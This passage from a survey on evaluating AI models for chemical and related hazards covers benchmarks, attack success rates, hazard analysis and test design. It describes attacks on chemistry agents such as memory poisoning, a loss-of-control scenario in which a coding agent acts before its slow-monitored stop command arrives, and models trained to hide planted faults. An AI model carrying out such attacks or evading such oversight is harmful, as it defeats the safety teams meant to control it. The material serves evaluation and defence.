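Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of structural features in the two molecules, and $c$ is the number they share. If one has 40 features, the other has 50, and they share 30, then $T$ is 0.5. A language model reads the hazard records of the molecules with the highest $T$ and predicts whether the new molecule has similar hazards.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues removed whole families of related structures from the database and tried to predict their known hazards. The best version was right about 80 per cent of the time on eight kinds of toxicity, compared with about 62 per cent for the same language model without the database.

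For some models, the method predicted that more than 90 per cent of the designed molecules would be toxic to the respiratory system, but some of these predictions are likely to be false alarms. On known compounds, the best version of the method was right about this kind of toxicity only 85 per cent of the time. If it were equally accurate for toxic and harmless molecules, it would flag at most 85 per cent, even if every molecule were toxic. It is therefore probably biased towards predicting toxicity, at least for these molecules.

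These scores are predictions, and nobody made the molecules and tested them for toxicity. The method will also probably miss a new molecule that is dangerous for a reason none of its closest relatives share.

### Agents with chemical tools

*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated environment to test AI agents that can search the literature, generate structures, predict properties and assess syntheses. Its 432 cases come from a grid, and the match with SciMT-Redteam's total is a coincidence. Six kinds of attack and four combinations of tools make 24 pairs. Six of these are impossible; for example, an attacker can't tamper with the memory of an agent that has none. Combining the remaining 18 pairs with eight classes of hazard and three kinds of task gives $18 \times 8 \times 3 = 432$ cases.

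The researchers covered every cell of this grid that an attack could fill. But the grid has only eight hazard classes, two of them for materials such as radioactive ones, and every target is a known hazard.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer contained a complete hazardous procedure. This happened in 442 of 1,728 runs, or 25.6 per cent. The rate was 37 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 36 for GPT-5.1, 21 for Qwen3.5 and 9 for Gemini 3 Flash. A separate AI judge decided whether each procedure was complete, but nobody checked whether the procedures would work.

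On the whole, attacks spread over many steps succeeded less often (24.6 per cent) than a single direct request (28.9 per cent). Planting false information in the agent's memory had the highest success rate, at 35 per cent, but this figure rests on only 96 runs, all using the agent with the most tools.

Yao and colleagues also tested existing chemistry agents on the cases and on matching harmless tasks. A multi-agent version of ChemGraph produced a complete hazardous procedure in only 1.5 per cent of cases, but it also completed only 4.9 per cent of the harmless tasks. Its low hazardous rate therefore mostly reflected a lack of capability, which readers could easily have mistaken for good safeguards without the harmless tasks. SKY, an agent built to write synthesis recipes, produced a complete hazardous procedure in 45 per cent of cases and completed 71 per cent of the harmless tasks.

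### How the sets compare

| Set | Source of hazards | Cases | What is scored | Check on quality | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciMT-Redteam | Questions by an AI agent, refined by hand | 432 | Harmlessness, with 115 benign queries for over-refusal | People rescored a sample | A systematic sweep of any list |
| *ChemSafetyBench* | About 1,700 substances, mostly from regulations | Over 30,000 | Knowledge, and the safety and quality of syntheses | GPT-4o used a hazard database | Syntheses with more than one step |
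| SoSBench, chemistry | Top ratings for flammability and instability | 500 | Compliance with harmful requests | Researchers labelled a sample of replies | Substances chosen for toxicity, and over-refusal |
| SciHazard | 1,548 controlled substances, plus scenarios | 2,400 hazardous, 600 legitimate | Severity, refusal, workability, novelty and over-refusal | Experts rated 173 replies and 360 severity labels | Most cells of its own grid |
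| SafeMolBench | 774 listed molecules, of which 618 remain | 3,702 | Attempts, correct procedures and over-refusal | People reviewed GPT-4o's verdicts | 156 molecules that software couldn't process |
| MolSafeEval | 83,925 known compounds, used for comparison | Output of 28 models | Predicted toxicity and other hazards | Predictions for known compounds | Harmful requests and refusals |
| ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench | Eight classes of known hazard | 432 | Complete hazardous procedures | A separate AI judge | New compounds, and whether procedures work |

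Tests of chemical knowledge can treat correct answers in opposite ways. ChemSafetyBench gives a model credit for correctly stating how toxic a substance is, because the answer could protect a student. In the multiple-choice test used for unlearning, a correct answer about a hazardous substance counts as a sign of danger. Each interpretation makes sense for a different user, but a single "chemical safety" score that combined them would mean very little.

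The sets also score refusals differently. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on SoSBench. SciHazard and SafeMolBench would reveal the excessive refusals because they include legitimate questions, although these are easier to classify than many real ones. For instance, neither set includes a request from a licensed manufacturer for a procedure to make a controlled drug, which may look the same as a criminal's request.

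### Beyond the list

Building a test set from an official list is much less arbitrary than picking cases by hand, because regulators chose the substances for stated reasons. Another team can rerun the test from the same edition of the list, and anyone can count what is missing, as Wang and colleagues did. The team still has to choose which lists to use, which ratings count and which entries to drop.

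However, developers can use the same lists to build their safeguards. Of the six defences Yao and colleagues tested, the most effective compared an agent's candidate substances with a registry of known hazards. It cut the attack success rate from 25.6 to 9.2 per cent, so some attacks still succeeded even though every target was a known hazard. The defence would presumably do much worse against a new compound, which would have no entry in the registry, but a test made up only of known hazards can't measure how much worse.

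Mixtures are even harder to cover, because these test sets mostly start from one hazardous substance at a time. A question includes a mixture only if a template or a language model happens to add one. Even pairing every substance on an official list would miss mixtures of ordinary household products that aren't on the list. A chemist who knows which products people keep at home could write better questions about these mixtures than software working from a list of controlled substances.

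## Planning a test for coverage

A team can start from an injury it wants to prevent, such as someone breathing toxic gas at home, rather than from a list of substances. It can then work out how a chatbot might contribute to that injury. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have long used this approach, which they call hazard analysis, to plan for safety.

### Working back from a loss

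System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one of the most influential methods. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), it grew out of engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex software systems. Most of these accidents begin with unsafe interactions between parts or inadequate controls, and few with a broken part.

Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses, and write a constraint for each one. Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. They then go through the controllers' actions one at a time. An action can be unsafe if a controller fails to take it when it is needed, takes it when it does harm, takes it too early or too late, or continues it too long or stops it too soon. Finally, the analysts look for possible causes.

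In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They based the company on public documents. The table shows one chain from their analysis.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control of the company's code or infrastructure |
| Hazard | The safeguards don't match what the model can actually do |
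| Constraint | If the model outgrows its safeguards, the company must notice, then strengthen them or restrict the model |
| Control action | The safety team stops a running copy of the agent |
| Unsafe version | The stop command comes after the agent has already done harm |
| Possible causes | A slow approval procedure, or a warning that sits in a queue |

Based on this chain, the company could stage an incident and time how long the safety team takes to stop the agent, a test that no set of prompts could provide. Carlucci and colleagues mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 180 commands in that time.

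Ordinary work can weaken safeguards. When a company upgrades its model, for example, its monitors may still be tuned to the old one. A test plan could therefore require new tests of the monitors after every upgrade.

The study is a demonstration, and nobody has confirmed that these hazards occur in a real company. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They don't rank the hazards because they have no data on how often each might occur. They used a language model to generate the possible causes, so they treat the results as candidates and not as a complete list.

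*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information, which the agent could cause by putting too much detail in an email. For instance, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why. A red team that looks only for jailbreaks would miss this leak because there is no attacker.

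Doshi and colleagues addressed the hazard with a rule that blocks any email containing information private to someone other than the recipient. They then used software to search a simplified model of the agent for sequences of steps that leak private data. The software found leaks without the rule and none with it. The result depends on private data being labeled correctly, and the team had not yet built the rule into a working agent. Still, the hazard analysis produced a safeguard at the design stage, before there was a system to red-team.

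The same steps work for the toxic gas. The hazard is that someone mixes two cleaning products on the chatbot's advice, and the control is the chatbot's warning. The warning could be missing, or it could come too late, at the end of a list of instructions the user is following step by step. A judge that checks only whether the reply contains a warning would score a reply with a late warning as safe. A chemist still has to identify which products are dangerous together.

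STPA takes a lot of skilled labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that uses a language model to do some of the work. The paper then applies STPA to the tool itself, and one hazard it identifies is that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also applies the method to AI, and includes a scenario in which an agent that flags conversations could swamp its human reviewers with false alarms.

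### Two levels of red teaming

Majumdar and colleagues also want to test more than the model, and divide red teaming into two levels. The system level covers seven stages in the life of an AI product. The table gives one concern from each stage, applied to the legal chatbot.

| Stage | Question for the legal chatbot |
|---|---|
| Inception | Would a printed table of deadlines do the job? |
| Design | Will tenants rely on an answer without checking it? |
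| Data | Which places' housing rules are missing from the data? |
| Development | Could outside software bring in a fault? |
| Deployment | What happens if the legal database goes offline? |
| Maintenance | Have the answers become less accurate as the law changed? |
| Retirement | What happens to tenants' conversations in old backups? |

Model-level testing is closer to what most AI companies now call red teaming. Testers look for the limits of the model's abilities, unusual inputs that reveal unexpected behaviour, and risks in the model itself. Majumdar and colleagues recommend an existing catalogue of 12 strategies and 35 techniques, drawn from interviews with practitioners.

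The teams at each level should share their findings. If the system team learns that tenants paste in letters from their landlords, the model team should test letters with hidden instructions. If the model team finds that the chatbot invents a deadline whenever the database returns nothing, the designers may need to change what happens when a search fails.

Majumdar and colleagues propose this scheme but report no trial of it, and they acknowledge that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI. The scheme also doesn't specify how much testing each stage needs, so a company could ask one question at each stage and report that it had covered all seven.

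### A grid with 1,200 combinations

The following illustration is the author's own. A team wants to test a chatbot for chemical hazards. Its grid has 10 hazard classes, 5 stages of work, 4 ways of naming a substance, 3 kinds of user and 2 interfaces:

$$10 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 1{,}200$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a harm that occurs in 1 of every 100 trials, the team needs 299 independent trials. Testing every combination that many times would take 358,800 trials in total. Software could perhaps judge them all at a reasonable cost. If a chemist spent five minutes on each reply, the work would take 29,900 hours, or about 15 years for one person.

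Pairwise coverage, which requires every two values to occur together at least once, needs far fewer test cases. There are 50 pairs of hazard class and stage, and each test case can contain only one, so the team needs at least 50 cases. With a careful arrangement, the same 50 cases also include all the other pairs, 211 in total.

These 50 cases would quickly expose a fault that occurs every time, such as a chatbot that never recognises SMILES strings as hazardous, but they are poor at finding rarer faults. If the chatbot fails once in 100 questions about a certain class and stage, a single trial will miss the fault 99 times out of 100. The cases can also miss faults that occur only when three particular values are combined. Each hazard class appears in only five cases, but there are eight combinations of naming and interface, so at least three of those combinations go untested in every class.

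| Plan | Combinations tested | Trials | What no failures would rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination, 299 times | 1,200 | 358,800 | A rate of 1 in 100 in any given combination |
| Every pair, once | 50 | 50 | An average rate above 5.8% across the 50 cases |
| Every pair, 299 times | 50 | 14,950 | A rate of 1 in 100 in any given case of the 50 |
| Two worst classes in full, pairs for the other eight, 299 times | 280 | 83,720 | A rate of 1 in 100 in any given combination of the 280 |

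The confidence level applies to one combination at a time. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100 for every combination, about 60 of the 1,200 would still show no failures by chance.

Suppose the team can run 12,000 trials, enough for ten in every combination. If none failed, the harm rate in a single combination could still be as high as 26 per cent, but each hazard class would have had 1,200 trials, which would put an upper limit of 0.25 per cent on its average rate. A class could stay within that limit and still contain a combination in which the chatbot fails one time in five. Alternatively, the team could run 300 trials in each of 40 combinations. If none failed, it could rule out a rate of 1 in 100 in each of them, but it would learn nothing directly about the other 1,160. The first plan makes sense if failures probably affect a whole class, and the second if the team has good reason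 to worry about those 40.

### What categories and severity add

Dividing a test into categories doesn't by itself find many more failures. If half of all possible questions produce harmful answers 10 per cent of the time and the other half never do, a team that asks 20 questions at random has a 36 per cent chance of finding no failures. Asking ten from each half only lowers that chance to 35 per cent. Asking all 20 from the risky half lowers it to 12 per cent, but a team that guesses the wrong half will find none.

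*STADS* (2018) recounts decades-old software-testing experiments in which testing every category found only slightly more errors than testing at random. *PSALM* (2025) cites proofs that taking tests from each category in proportion to its size does at least as well as random testing, whatever the categories are. A grid of categories therefore mainly helps the team see what it hasn't tested. To find more failures with the same budget, the team also needs some idea of where those failures are.

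A team may also test some categories more than others because their harms are more severe. It might accept a harm rate of 1 in 100 for bad advice on removing stains but want to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 for help with poisons, which takes 2,995 trials per combination. This departs from proportional sampling and loses its guarantee, because the team is no longer trying to find as many failures as possible.

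Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested how much severity can help. They used 824 recorded trials of an airline booking agent in 70 scenarios. Failures in scenarios with irreversible actions counted five points, and failures in simple lookups counted one. Their program keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario and updates it after every trial. To pick the next trial, it draws a rate $\tilde{\theta}_i$ at random from each range, multiplies it by the severity score $I_i$, and runs the scenario with the highest product:

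$$V_i = I_i\,\tilde{\theta}_i$$

With 50 trials, the program earned 86 per cent of the points available to someone who knew all the results in advance. Spreading the trials evenly earned 25 per cent. A simpler rule, which followed observed failures and ignored severity, earned 66 per cent, and adding severity to that rule raised its score to 82 per cent. The program's advantage shrank as the number of trials grew, because spreading 700 trials evenly was enough to find most of the failures.

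These results may not carry over to rare chemical harms. At least a quarter of the recorded trials were failures, so the program soon had some to learn from. In a test where nearly every reply is harmless, it would have little to learn from except the severity scores. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury gave full points for repeated failures in the same scenario, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the program found many different faults. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

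### Recording the plan and checking the test

After testing, readers need to know what conclusions the results support. Kaur proposes a 22-field template that the team completes for each category of harm and each model. The team states the threat model, how it attacked, what counts as one trial, and the exact numbers of trials and failures. Other fields record how strongly results cluster, the upper bounds on the harm rate, and how well the procedure distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones. The team also reports whether results persist after rewording and against types of attack it held back.

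Two fields are unusual. In the first, the company states the strongest claim that the test's design can support. For a harm that probably occurs about once in 10,000 questions, a company that found no failures in 520 questions could report only an upper bound of 1 in 174. In the second, the company states whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable test of this kind to detect. If so, the company should also name the other evidence it relies on.

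Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. Developers could fill in many of the template's fields with almost no extra work. Kaur's claim that they already hold the data for every field is doubtful, because the template also asks for the procedure's success rate against an acceptably safe model and a comparison with real attack traffic, both of which Kaur admits are hard to get.

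The template covers one category at a time, so a company could complete it for explosives and never mention that it skipped poisons. Kaur therefore also wants companies to register their categories, target harm rates, sampling methods and decision rules before they decide on a release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, records whether the makers of a test published a dated plan before they built it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds the history of pilot tests to the list, since a team that tried fifteen versions of a prompt could otherwise report only the most convenient one.

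Researchers have tried registration on related problems. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), they tested 14 models, registered their full method on 25 March 2026, and then ran it on six models released later, so they couldn't have adjusted the method to suit those six.

Outsiders can tell that researchers departed from their test plan only if the plan was registered. The registered plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models withhold medical information that patients need, excluded data from pilot tests, but 540 of the 785 detailed scores came from a pilot. Only 245 of the 3,600 responses in the main run received detailed scores. The researchers list these departures themselves, so readers can take them into account.

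Registration has a drawback if the model's developers can read the plan. Ren and colleagues found that early review by defence teams can narrow what testers try. Testers could avoid this by depositing a sealed, dated plan and opening it after the test.

A plan should also include a positive control. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies a range of models that were deliberately given faults and trained, to varying degrees, not to disclose them, because a model that discloses its fault when asked is too easy a control. It cites an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. This result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent.

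Testers also need a clean model for comparison. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested ten attacks on models with planted behaviours and on matching models without them. The attacks drew out the supposedly hidden behaviour from both at indistinguishable rates. A team that had tested only the altered models might have thought its attacks worked.

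### Tests that developers haven't seen

Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, or developers can deliberately train on them. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety test, released 30 per cent of its cases and kept the rest private. The paper then tested two systems built to exploit the public cases, one by adding the expert answers to its prompt and the other by further training. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

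Safety filters show a similar gap. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the filter with the best overall accuracy did 57 percentage points worse on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 published ones. Some of the drop is probably because the new prompts were harder, since they disguised harmful requests as professional work while the published ones were openly harmful.

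Publishing a test's questions doesn't always inflate scores. In *GIM* (2026), a test of general ability, 47 model set-ups ranked nearly the same on the public and private questions, with a correlation of 0.97. Safety tests may be more vulnerable to this, since developers routinely train models to refuse known harmful requests.

Kaur wants independent bodies to hold private test sets under controlled access, but outsiders can't audit the coverage of questions they can't read. For benchmarks in general, *Know2Guess* (2026) suggests combining a public set for development and auditing with a hidden set that a trusted body refreshes regularly and releases after a delay. For the most dangerous chemistry questions, the body might have to publish only the number of questions in each category. It would also need the developer to agree not to keep the prompts, because running the test on the developer's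 servers reveals them.

Alampara and colleagues point to another example, the protein-structure competition CASP. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have given teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. The teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. Nobody can train on the answers because they aren't public. Alampara and colleagues note that such competitions need a trusted third party and have been rare in chemistry, though a recent one covers polymer properties.

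Alampara and colleagues discuss competitions as a way to evaluate models in general, and treat red teaming separately. In a safety competition, an independent body might write new requests for each round, test every company's model in the same week and then retire the requests. This would address what Alampara and colleagues consider a major weakness of red teaming, that its results are hard to compare. CASP checks predicted protein structures against measured ones, but a safety competition would have to rely on judges to decide whether an answer was right. It would also have to keep some retired requests secret.

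### Leaving room for surprises

A grid can easily become a checklist. Once a company reports the share of cells it has filled, testers have a reason to fill the rest with easy cases and little reason to pursue an odd reply that doesn't fit any cell. Minimum trial numbers and positive controls make it harder to fill cells with easy cases, but they don't identify rows missing from the grid.

Another problem with publishing the categories is that developers can train for them. The training succeeds if it makes the model safer on all questions about poisons, for example. If the model only learns to refuse familiar wording, private test questions should reveal the weakness. But neither the training nor the private questions help with hazards outside the published list, which developers may neglect because nobody will test for them.

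The usual advice is to keep part of the testing budget for open-ended search. Bengio and colleagues list exploring new risks as one purpose of red teaming, alongside expert testing of a single domain. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes how to combine exploration with a fixed plan. Testers first search freely, and the team then turns some of the successful attacks into repeatable tests that can be added to the next round's plan.

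There is little evidence on how large the open-ended share should be. In the airline study, the simpler rules chose 10 per cent of their trials at random, but only from the same 70 scenarios. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts of rare failures to choose between a cheap attacking model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. That helps to divide a budget between attacking models aimed at the same harmful output, but not between a grid and a search for new harms. *STADS* describes a combination of random and systematic testing that would be more efficient than either alone, but the technique is hypothetical and concerns ordinary software.

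A team could instead adjust the share as it goes, with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If $n$ trials have revealed $f_1$ kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is roughly

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose 400 open-ended trials of the legal chatbot reveal nine kinds of failure, four of them only once. The next trial has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing a tenth kind. If, after 800 trials, only one kind has been seen just once, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the team might move some of its budget back to the grid. The estimate assumes that the testers keep searching in the same way, and it covers only failures that the judge recognises. A low figure may mean that these testers have run out of ideas, so the team should give some trials to people with a different background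 before stopping the search.
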